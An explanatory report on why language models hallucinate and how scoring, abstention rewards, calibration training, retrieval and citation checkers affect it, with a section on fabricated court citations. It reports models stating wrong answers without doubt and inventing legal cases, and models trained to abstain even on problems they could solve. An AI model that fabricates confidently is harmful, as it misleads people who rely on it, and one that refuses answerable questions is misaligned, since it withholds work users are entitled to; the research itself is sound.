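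*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) shows how often models guess when a question lacks a detail needed to answer it. The study gave five open models 142 factual questions, first in full and then with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on 34% of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong. Across both versions, 75% of wrong answers expressed no doubt. These results are consistent with training that rewards guessing, but raters' preference for confident answers could also explain them, and the study does not test the cause.

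The study also shows how easily graders can treat abstention as failure. Its rubric counted a request for clarification as an abstention, but the two raters marked many such requests as incorrect. Sadi and colleagues later relabelled 247 clarification requests and refusals as abstentions.

### What abstention costs a developer

A developer who trains a model to abstain risks losing customers to a rival whose model always answers. Kate Soule, director of product management for IBM's Granite models, told the podcast that accuracy currently takes priority over everything else, but she also warned against the opposite extreme, models that constantly abstain. In the experiment above, the consistency check left 30% to 49% of questions unanswered, depending on the model. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, such as when a particular Mexican politician was vice president, so users with everyday questions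 would probably get fewer refusals.

Storchan goes further in his title, claiming that ChatGPT's business model depends on hallucinations. He says OpenAI is moving from promising an infallible source of answers to offering an assistant that works with search and other tools, which makes false answers less of a threat to the product. But he also argues that people cannot check every claim as AI systems take on longer tasks, so models will have to check their own work to become fully reliable. That gives developers a commercial reason to reduce errors.

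Which of these pressures is stronger depends on what users do when a model abstains. Some will be grateful for the warning, and others will switch to a chatbot that gives them an answer, even a false one. Opinions from people in the industry can't settle this, but a developer could test it by giving some users a version that abstains more often and counting how many keep using it.

Some methods also require more computation. The consistency check needs two answers and a comparison, so the model runs three times for each question instead of once. Kalai and colleagues chose it for its simplicity and mention that more efficient methods exist. A model that learns during post-training to abstain needs no extra runs when it answers, and "I don't know" takes little computation because it is short.

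Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how sure a model should be before it answers. Ordinary benchmark questions are more realistic in this respect than open rubrics. A model could learn to follow every stated threshold and still guess when a user doesn't state one. A developer could set a default threshold in the instructions it adds to each conversation, but somebody would have to choose it, and a question about a drug dose needs a higher threshold than a pub quiz question. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests without a stated rule could instead measure how well a model judges the seriousness of an error, though they consider this hard to do.

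### Changes in scoring

By the time the Nature paper appeared in April 2026, some developers were reporting more than accuracy. Anthropic used the net score in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document describing the model's tests. OpenAI had published separate rates for correct answers, errors and abstentions when it compared GPT-5-mini with o4-mini. AA-Omniscience, an independent test of factual knowledge, also deducts points for wrong answers. But Kalai and colleagues still described accuracy-based scoring as prevalent, and they named no leaderboard that had adopted open rubrics. The two 2026 studies of stated penalties mentioned earlier are experiments and do not change how any leaderboard ranks models.

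In OpenAI's 2025 announcement of the work, Kalai and colleagues argued that extra tests of this kind would have little effect while hundreds of others still rewarded guessing. They want the main benchmarks to change, which is feasible because it requires only new instructions and a new scoring formula for existing questions, but the organisations that run the benchmarks would have to agree. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which competes on these leaderboards and would find it easier to train its models to abstain if its rivals faced the same penalty.

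Changing pretraining would be riskier. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the paper, told IBM Think that developers could penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction during pretraining. But he warned that this might harm overall performance, because researchers do not fully understand why next-token prediction works as well as it does.

If the argument is right, one cause of hallucination is a scoring convention that people can change. Present error rates would then not follow from the nature of language models, but new scoring might still not be enough to remove the errors. The four models scored below zero at high penalties even when they were given the rule, and no one has shown how much training under such rules would improve them. Under a penalty for wrong answers, a model can score better by distinguishing answers that are 90% likely to be right from those that are 60% likely,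 but it still needs a way to tell them apart.

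## Whether a model can tell what it does not know, and say so

The claim that better training can remove hallucination assumes that something in a model's computation distinguishes the questions the model can answer from those it can't, and that training can make the model act on this signal by abstaining or expressing doubt. The evidence for the first assumption is older, and some of it comes from base models, which have not been trained to abstain.

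### Asking a model about its own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each model assigned to each lettered option. The largest models were well calibrated in this format. Calibration improved with size but got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

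Most questions people ask don't come with options, so the researchers also tested open-ended questions. They had a model write an answer, showed it that answer and asked whether it was true. The probability the model gave to "true" helped separate right answers from wrong ones, especially when the model was also shown several other answers it had written to the same question. Accuracy was higher among the answers that the model rated above 50%, but the models tended to overrate their own answers.

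In a third test, the researchers trained models to predict from the question alone how often they would answer it correctly. If a model got a question right in 12 of 30 attempts, for example, the target was 40%. Models trained this way on trivia could partly predict which arithmetic, programming and story-completion tasks they would get right, but their percentages for these new tasks were poorly calibrated.

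A model's prediction of whether it will answer a question correctly might reflect only how hard the question is for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, so the predictions seem to depend partly on what the particular model has learned.

### Features that hold back an answer

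Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a search for such a signal in the chatbot Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced how features, which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to recognisable concepts, affect one another. They found a circuit that is active by default and makes the model reply that it has too little information to answer. When a question is about someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress this circuit and the model answers. When the question is about the unknown name Michael Batkin, the circuit stays active and the model declines to answer.

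The researchers then directly switched on the "known answer" features for a question about Batkin, and Claude quite consistently answered that he plays chess. The features therefore help cause the model to answer.

The same mechanism can produce hallucinations without interference. If Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, the "known entity" features may still suppress the default, and the model then makes something up. The signal in these cases reflects how familiar the name is, not whether the model has the fact the user wants. A similar error might explain why chatbots invented titles for Kalai's dissertation, since his name appears on many papers, but Anthropic traced only its own model. Its method also captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

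*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) suggests that the signal already exists after pretraining. The study found patterns in a base model that mark people and things as known or unknown. Altering these patterns in the chat version made it refuse questions about known entities, or invent details about unknown ones that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Post-training seems to have put an existing mechanism to a new use, which would mean developers don't have to create the signal from nothing.

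### Comparing several answers

Users can't see these features, but they can ask the same question several times. A model that has learned a fact well should keep giving the same answer, while a model that is guessing should give different ones. Comparing the texts word for word doesn't work, because one answer can have many wordings. Semantic entropy, a measure that Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, solves this by first grouping answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. If p<sub>k</sub> is the share of answers in group k, then

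H = −Σ p<sub>k</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>k</sub>

H is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more meanings. In the invented example below, a model answers three questions about where somebody was born, ten times each, and never uses the same wording twice.

| Question | Answers grouped by meaning | Entropy of the wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
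| A | Vienna 8, Graz 2 | 3.32 | 0.72 |
| B | Vienna, Graz, Linz, Salzburg and Innsbruck, 2 each | 3.32 | 2.32 |
| C | Vienna 10 | 3.32 | 0 |

If the developer sets a limit of 1, the model answers questions A and C and abstains on question B. But suppose the person in question C was really born in Graz, and the model learned the wrong answer, Vienna, from many websites. Semantic entropy can detect guesses, but it misses learned errors like this one because the model repeats them every time.

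Farquhar and colleagues used entropy in 2024 to detect confabulations, errors in which answers vary arbitrarily. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) studied the spread of answers in ten base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They collected 150 answers from each model to each of 200 questions about recurring events, and kept only the questions that a model sometimes answered correctly. Correct answers were closer to each other in meaning than false ones, but the two overlapped too much for distance alone to separate them. With 30 to 50 labelled answers, a program could classify the rest with an F1 score, which reflects both missed errors and false alarms, above 90%. Most of the labels came from another language model, whose labels matched those of human judges in 88% of the cases they checked.

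So a model can hallucinate about a fact that it gets right on another attempt. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found a related problem using 2,925 questions about scientists. Each question gives a description that broadly fits two similar scientists, then adds a fact that rules one out. GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. A signal of missing knowledge may not catch such errors, because the model has the knowledge but fails to apply it.

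### What a detector can learn without labelled errors

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether a program could in principle detect hallucination by learning only from true statements. In their mathematical setting, each of many possible worlds determines which statements are true. The detector receives true statements one at a time and eventually sees all of them. It can also check whether the language model would produce a given statement. After each step, it guesses whether the model ever produces a falsehood. It succeeds if, in every possible world and for every model, its guesses eventually become correct and stay correct.

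A hallucination detector that learns from true statements provably exists only if a program could work out from the same statements which possible world it is in. Each world is a different set of true statements, and for most collections of worlds this is impossible. In a simple example, the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. They are all true in one world, and in each of the others only the first n are true, for some number n. A language model that produces every statement hallucinates in every world except the one where they are all true. However many true statements the detector has seen, they fit both that world and others where the model hallucinates, so it cannot be sure which case it is in.

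Suppose the detector sees only statement 1, repeated. It must eventually report hallucination, because statement 1 may be the only true one. The examples then add statement 2 and repeat both statements until the detector reports hallucination again, then add statement 3, and so on. Every statement eventually appears, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinates, yet the detector wrongly reports hallucination infinitely many times.

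A detector can catch hallucinations if the true statements follow a helpful pattern. Suppose the true statements are the multiples of an unknown number. The detector can find that number by taking the greatest common divisor of the examples, and can then look for outputs that aren't multiples of it. Karbasi and colleagues give this example and mistakenly claim that no detector can succeed there, but the mistake doesn't affect their theorem.

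Detection always becomes possible if the detector is given labelled errors. It can assume that the model doesn't hallucinate until it finds a statement labelled "false" that the model would produce. If the model does hallucinate, such a statement will eventually appear. But this guarantee assumes that the labels eventually cover every possible statement, and it sets no limit on how long that takes, so it gives no assurance about a claim that nobody has checked.

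Detectors can still be useful despite the impossibility result, since semantic entropy catches some errors without any labels. The result also helps explain why post-training matters, because graders can label a model's own errors at that stage.

### A reward for abstaining

Reinforcement learning can use those marks to change when a model answers. A common method compares the scores of several responses to the same question, then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

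Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. If a group of eight responses contains one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the average score is −0.5. Abstentions score above this average, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on such questions. If the group contains five correct answers, one wrong one and two abstentions, the average is +0.5 and the model becomes less likely to abstain. Abstention therefore increases only where wrong answers outnumber correct ones, as the threshold rule for a one-point penalty requires.

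If abstentions also score −1, only a correct answer can score above average, so training never favours abstaining over guessing. If none of the eight responses in the group is correct, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two rewards on small models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with other language models as graders. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on CRAG with retrieved documents, as percentages of all questions. The last two columns are calculated from the two before them.

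| Version of the model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Abstention scored like an error | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 20.8 |
| Abstention scored 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 |

Scoring abstentions at 0 instead of like errors halved the share of wrong answers and lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. On the hardest questions, which almost no version of the model could answer, the version that got 0 points for abstaining did so 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest, while the version that lost a point for abstaining was wrong on nearly all of them. The overall result held with three different graders, which put the share of wrong answers between 18% and 20%.

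This tests the argument about incentives more directly than Kalai and colleagues' experiment with four commercial models, which involved no training. Here the starting model and the questions were the same, so the difference between guessing and abstaining came from the reward alone. The result shows that the choice of reward matters, but not that public leaderboards caused developers to choose the wrong one.

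### A reward for accurate confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how likely each answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with a method called RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives the reward

R = c − (q − c)<sup>2</sup>

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have used since 1950. A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.81. At 30% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.51 and a wrong one loses only 0.09.

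For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the expected reward is −0.27 if the model states 90% confidence and +0.09 if it states 30%. In general, the model does best to state the true probability p, which gives an expected reward of p<sup>2</sup>. Since p<sup>2</sup> rises with p, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

If the Brier score were the whole reward, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Adding the point for correctness removes this incentive, but it doesn't work with every scoring rule. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the squared one, an answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.31, even if the model states exactly 30% confidence. The model would do better to deliberately give a wrong answer with 0% confidence, because the reward for that is 0.

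Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often had to answer from incomplete evidence. They tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets, including trivia, science and mathematics. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, so an error of 0.37 means an average gap of 37 percentage points.

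| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The middle row is what one would expect from a model that claims to be certain of every answer, because such a model's calibration error equals its share of wrong answers. RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. Prompting the middle-row model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of RLCR's improvement came from its reward.

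A well-calibrated model can still be poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the RLCR model assigns higher confidence to the right one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If a developer had the model abstain whenever its confidence fell below a limit, the limit would block many correct answers and let many wrong ones through. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) proposes a similar reward that also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

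### Training that adds hallucinations

Post-training can also make a model worse at recalling facts it has already learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family on short factual questions and answers. Before training, they asked the base model each question many times with different example prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training data while keeping the amount of data constant.

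The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than familiar ones. When training stopped early, after five to ten passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they did almost no harm. After 50 passes, it had learned all of them, and its answers to other questions had got worse. Accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points for every tenth of the training data that consisted of unknown facts the model had learned.

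The most extreme case was a model trained only on unknown facts. On test questions that the base model had consistently answered correctly, this model's accuracy was 96% when training stopped early but 56% after 50 passes. A model trained for just as long on well-known facts still got 98% of these questions right. Long training therefore hurt accuracy mainly when the facts were new to the model.

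A common explanation is that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to state things it has no basis for. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence for a different mechanism, in which newly learned names become more probable even in unrelated contexts. In either case, developers can stop training early or remove unfamiliar facts from the training data, which prevented most of the harm in Gekhman and colleagues' study without lowering performance.

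Reinforcement learning has a different side effect, which is that a model can answer problems that have no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on competition mathematics and then gave them such problems. In one original problem, somebody writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 and erases one of them, and the task is to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The altered version leaves out "starting with 1", so the erased number could be any of several. A model trained in the standard way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

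Standard training reduced how often models declined unanswerable problems, in some cases by more than 80%. The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for replying "I don't know" to them. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model declined 8% of unanswerable word problems after standard training and 85% after training on the mixed set. For unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, the share rose from 9% to 99%.

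However, a model may learn to recognise questions that nobody can answer, such as problems with missing conditions, without learning which facts it lacks, such as birthdays it never saw in training. The answerable questions in the tests were all mathematical, so the 99% figure could partly reflect a model that now declines too many factual questions. The mixture also had less effect on a smaller model specialised in mathematics, which declined only 4% of the word problems.

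### Giving the model a source

Retrieval can reduce hallucination without retraining. Software searches a collection of documents or the web, selects passages that seem relevant and adds them to the user's question. This helps most with facts that were rare in the training data or that have changed since. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model's estimate of its chance of answering correctly rose when they supplied relevant material.

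In Wei and colleagues' tests, retrieval without extra training helped one model much more than the other. Averaged over four sets of questions, it raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 23% to 39% and cut its share of wrong answers from 61% to 47%. The Llama model's accuracy rose from 32% to 38%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 53% to 54% because it abstained less often. After training with the reward that scores abstentions at 0, the Llama model got 44% of questions right and 19% wrong with retrieval.

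Giving a model a source doesn't always help. The search may return a passage that is false or doesn't contain the answer, and a model that rarely abstains will then answer anyway. Even if the passage is correct, the model can follow a familiar association from training instead.

Hu and colleagues measured this tendency with 500 questions about everyday choices, in which one option looks attractive but violates a condition stated in the prompt. The DeepSeek model they tested chose wrongly in 36% of cases, Claude in 16%, GPT in 9% and Gemini in 4%. The questions were deliberate traps, so these rates don't indicate how often models misread ordinary documents, but they show that a model can overlook a condition stated in its prompt. Models also still make errors on the HalluHard benchmark, even when they can search the web.

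Retrieval makes errors easier to find. A reader or a second program can compare a claim with the passage that supposedly supports it, which is much simpler than deciding whether the claim is true.

### What caution costs

A model that abstains more will abstain on some questions it would have got right. Wei and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining and trained a separate version of the Llama model with each value. The second column gives the confidence above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, and the last three are percentages of all CRAG questions.

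| Reward for abstaining | Answer only if more than this sure | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 percentage points and correct ones by only 1.1 points. The next increase cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and correct ones by 6.1 points. Whether the second increase is worthwhile depends on how the model is used.

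Some methods reduce accuracy far more than this. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to reply "I don't know" to the training questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. On school mathematics, which this training did not include, the model then abstained on 91% of problems and answered 2% correctly. It had answered 83% correctly before the fine-tuning, so it had learned to abstain even on problems it could solve. A model trained by reinforcement learning with a score of 0 for abstaining avoided this and still answered 85% correctly.

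The evidence that this training transfers to new subjects is weaker. Training on CRAG also reduced wrong answers on three other sets of factual questions, but on the hardest set, about half of the answers the Llama model still gave were wrong, even with retrieval. RLCR's calibration error was seven times as large on other datasets as on the kind of question it was trained on. On some of those datasets, the model also gave high confidence to several answers that contradict one another.

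The main experiments with these rewards used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, much smaller than leading commercial models. Larger models may do better, since Kadavath and colleagues found that self-evaluation improves with size. But the four commercial models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, despite their size, abstained less often than a stated threshold required.

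## The argument that errors drive progress

Rewards for abstaining teach a model something only if it sometimes gives wrong answers, because graders otherwise have nothing to penalise. Some writers go much further and argue that hallucinations are a stepping stone to reliable AI. Their argument has four premises:

1. Learners improve by making errors.
2. Visible hallucinations prompted people to develop new methods of verification, transparency and training.
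3. Those methods made later systems more reliable.
4. Without the hallucinations, the methods would not have come, or would have come later.

If all four are true, hallucinations helped to make AI more reliable. Some versions add that people should tolerate or even welcome them.

### Children, mutations and stress tests

The blog post *Embracing Imperfection* (2025) compares AI systems to children, who explore, stumble and learn from their mistakes. *Analyzing AI Hallucinations* gives a more practical version of the argument, describing hallucinations as stress tests that show where a model mistakes correlation for causation and push developers towards better training data and systems that combine statistical learning with logical rules. Others compare hallucinations to genetic mutations, which evolution depends on even though most are useless or harmful. UNU's *The Serendipity of AI* also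 uses the phrase "stepping stones", but for scientific discovery, which is a separate claim because an error could inspire a scientist without making the next model more accurate.

Both analogies leave out how errors are corrected. A child who touches a hot stove learns from it immediately, but a chatbot learns from a false answer only if somebody notices the error and a developer later uses it in training. Evolution needs selection as well as mutation, and harmful mutations tend to die out with the organisms that carry them. But when a chatbot invents a court case, the harm falls on the person who relies on it, and the model doesn't change.

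The argument also conflates three claims of different strength: that a model must make errors during training, that errors must reach the public, and that public errors merely happened to help. Experiments can test the first claim, but the other two require historical evidence.

### Learning from wrong answers

The best evidence that a model can learn from its own errors comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 7,500 problems. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program marked them right or wrong. The researchers trained one version only to make the right solutions more likely and another only to make the wrong solutions less likely. For comparison, they trained a third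 with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns from both.

The table shows the percentage of test problems each version solved, in a single attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts. MATH is a set of competition-style problems, and AIME 2025 is a harder competition.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
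| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

On MATH, training the model only on its wrong answers, with no reward for right ones, raised its single-attempt score by 12.5 percentage points, almost as much as PPO did. Training only on right answers lowered the score when the model had 256 attempts. This training concentrates probability on solutions the model has already found, so repeated attempts become more alike.

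Penalizing a wrong answer can raise the probability of the right one because probabilities add up to 1. The model computes a score for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. If a wrong solution contains token y, training lowers the score of y in proportion to p(y)(1 − p(y)) and raises the score of every other token v in proportion to p(y)p(v). Suppose a model assigns a probability of 50% to the wrong answer 6, 30% to the right answer 7, and 20% to another wrong answer, 2. Penalizing 6 in one large update could lower it to 41% and raise 7 to 36% and 2 to 23%. The right answer gains more than 2 does because it was already more likely.

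This method therefore depends on what the model has already learned. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method refines existing knowledge and does not introduce entirely new behaviour. For a birthday that a model has never seen, penalising one wrong date raises the probability of the other 364, and 363 of those are wrong too. If the model already gives some probability to "I don't know", the penalties raise that as well, so they can help teach the model to abstain, but they can't teach it the correct date.

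*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) defends penalties on more general grounds, arguing that it is more efficient to specify what to avoid because errors can be listed one by one, whereas good responses vary continuously with context. This may be true of rules of conduct, but for facts such as birthdays it is usually more efficient to specify the right answer than to list the wrong ones.

The results also don't show that learning from errors is necessary. Training on right answers alone raised the single-attempt MATH score by 10.9 points, and on AIME it did slightly better than training on wrong answers alone. But a model that fails more than a third of its attempts will produce errors whenever it practises, whether or not the training uses them. Even pretraining works by reducing prediction errors, though it doesn't require showing anyone a false statement.

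In *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model learned to imitate long solutions whose final answers were wrong. It outscored the standard instruction-trained model by about 32% on a mathematics competition, but scored 5–10% below a model that imitated solutions with right answers. The researchers found useful steps in the failed solutions, such as passages that reconsider an approach, and the gain came largely from these sound parts. They attribute the remaining gap to the flawed steps.

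*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) trained one copy of a model on questions with correct answers and another copy on questions with incorrect answers. The combined system answers a multiple-choice question by picking the option that is most likely under the first copy relative to the second. In one phase of training, the incorrect examples improved accuracy much more than the correct ones. Multiple-choice tests already include wrong options, so a developer can get such examples without needing a model to hallucinate.

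Penalizing text can also make a model more likely to produce it. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) describes a specially designed setup in which certain passwords appeared only in training examples that discouraged a small model from producing them. The model still guessed those passwords 13% more often than chance.

None of these errors had to reach a user. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote 8,192 solutions per batch, which only a program had to check. The evidence on training therefore supports letting models make mistakes where a checker can catch them, but it doesn't support releasing a model that makes them when people use it.

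### Invented court cases since 2023

Invented legal citations are a good test of whether public errors drive progress, because courts have documented them for more than three years. On 22 June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The software developer Simon Willison suspected at the time that the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes, an assumption he later called naive (Willison, 2025).

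The later numbers come mostly from Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public register of court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions worldwide in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, reported that the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Among the US entries, Vaquill counted 4 involving a lawyer in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In Britain, the count in Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

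These figures count court decisions, and nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text, so they can't show whether the error rate has risen or fallen. More lawyers now use AI, and judges have learned to look for fake citations. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The figures do show that publicity and sanctions have not stopped the problem.

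Sanctions have been uneven. Vaquill found a median payment of $3,000 among the 158 US entries in which a lawyer's case led to a payment of more than a dollar. The largest was $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These figures can include the other side's legal fees. Several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had been honest once the problem came to light. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a court rule requiring verification that the authorities cited in a filing exist and are accurately cited, although a federal appeals court considered and declined to adopt a certification rule for AI use. All these measures try to make people check citations, but they don't change how often a model invents a case.

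The register only records errors, but people have used such records to build tools. Charlotin developed an automated reference checker from his. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, used real court filings to classify the errors, then planted errors of these types in 1,300 excerpts from briefs and tested whether AI systems could find them. GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score was only 55.0%. If both figures cover the same items, about six in ten of its warnings were false. A lawyer could still use such a checker to decide what to read first, but would waste a good deal of time on false warnings.

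Simple lookup is more dependable for catching citations to cases that don't exist. In 2024, the non-profit Free Law Project launched a service that checks a document's citations against a collection that now exceeds 18 million. But Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts* reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which only 53% were fabricated citations, while 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. Hicks notes that Free Law Project's tool shows whether a case exists, not whether it supports the argument.

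Legal research products that use retrieval appear to make fewer errors in the first place. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested leading commercial products and found that they hallucinated on 17–33% of queries. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a set of test questions on US law, cites evidence that general-purpose models invent authorities far more often. But 17% is a high rate for a product that lawyers pay for, and about 30 to 40 of the US entries involving lawyers name a tool sold to the profession. Publicity has also not made every seller more open. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that the market leaders were absent from an independent comparison of research tools.

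Newer benchmarks grade legal answers more strictly. *Legal Research Bench* gives no partial credit, so an answer scores zero if it fails any item on an expert's checklist. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training a language model, explains that this is because a partly correct legal answer can look sound while leaving out a critical point. A fabricated case that causes an item to fail therefore reduces the score for the whole answer to zero. However, "I don't know" would normally score zero too, so this scoring still rewards guessing. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) records errors about the law separately from errors in how a system reached its answer, since an unsound procedure can produce a correct conclusion. These benchmarks will reduce errors only if developers use the results to change their models.

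In this history, retrieval produced the clearest reduction in how often a tool invents law. Researchers introduced retrieval-augmented generation in 2020, three years before *Mata*.

### From a discovered error to a better model

Researchers may document an error well and still not know how to repair the model. Rathkopf contrasts neural networks with traditional scientific models, in which researchers can often trace a wrong output to a particular parameter and correct it. In a neural network, it is unclear whether individual parameters represent anything. He concludes that finding an error does not directly provide a way to make the model more reliable. If he is right, visible errors alone are not enough to justify the step from the stepping-stone argument's second premise to its third.

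One reply is that training can reduce errors without locating their cause. Zhu and colleagues needed only a right-or-wrong mark for each solution. The training procedure then calculated how each parameter affected the probability of the wrong answer and adjusted all the parameters slightly. In the abstention experiments on small Llama models, changing the reward halved the share of wrong answers in the same way. This statistical method needs many marked answers and doesn't guarantee that any particular error will disappear.

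Rathkopf's own case study includes another indirect way to reduce errors. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of molecules, tended to invent compact structures for parts of proteins that have no stable shape. Its developers added training examples from another model, which represents such regions as loose loops. They reported that this greatly reduced the hallucinations but did not eliminate them. They made this correction before publishing the model and didn't have to trace the fault to a parameter. Rathkopf's objection is therefore strong against the idea that developers can repair errors one by one, but much weaker against the idea that they can improve models through data and rewards.

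He argues that reliability can come from the workflow around a model. AlphaFold 3 generates many candidate structures for each molecule, and a separate procedure ranks them. The procedure uses a part of the network that learns to predict errors, along with rules from chemistry, such as a penalty when atoms of different chains overlap. In the developers' tests on independent data, the selected structures became more accurate as the number of candidates grew. The program also gives a confidence score for each part of the chosen structure, so scientists know which parts to treat with caution. The model still hallucinates, but fewer of its errors affect scientists' conclusions.

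Rathkopf stresses that this works only where people already know enough about the subject to recognise an error. Citation lookup meets that condition because databases list the cases courts have decided, though no database lists every proposition a case supports.

A developer also has to learn of an error before acting on it. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 US register entries involving a lawyer list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified", so in most of these cases a developer could not learn from the public record whose model was at fault. A court decision that doesn't name the product is poor feedback, though companies may also learn about errors from complaints and their own logs.

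### Whether the remedies needed public errors

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened since 2023 without the invented cases. Some remedies clearly didn't depend on them. Commercial services have tracked for decades whether court decisions are still good law. Kadavath and colleagues were studying whether models can judge their own answers in 2022, a year before *Mata*. Developers could also have discovered the problem themselves by asking a model for cases on a point of law and looking them up.

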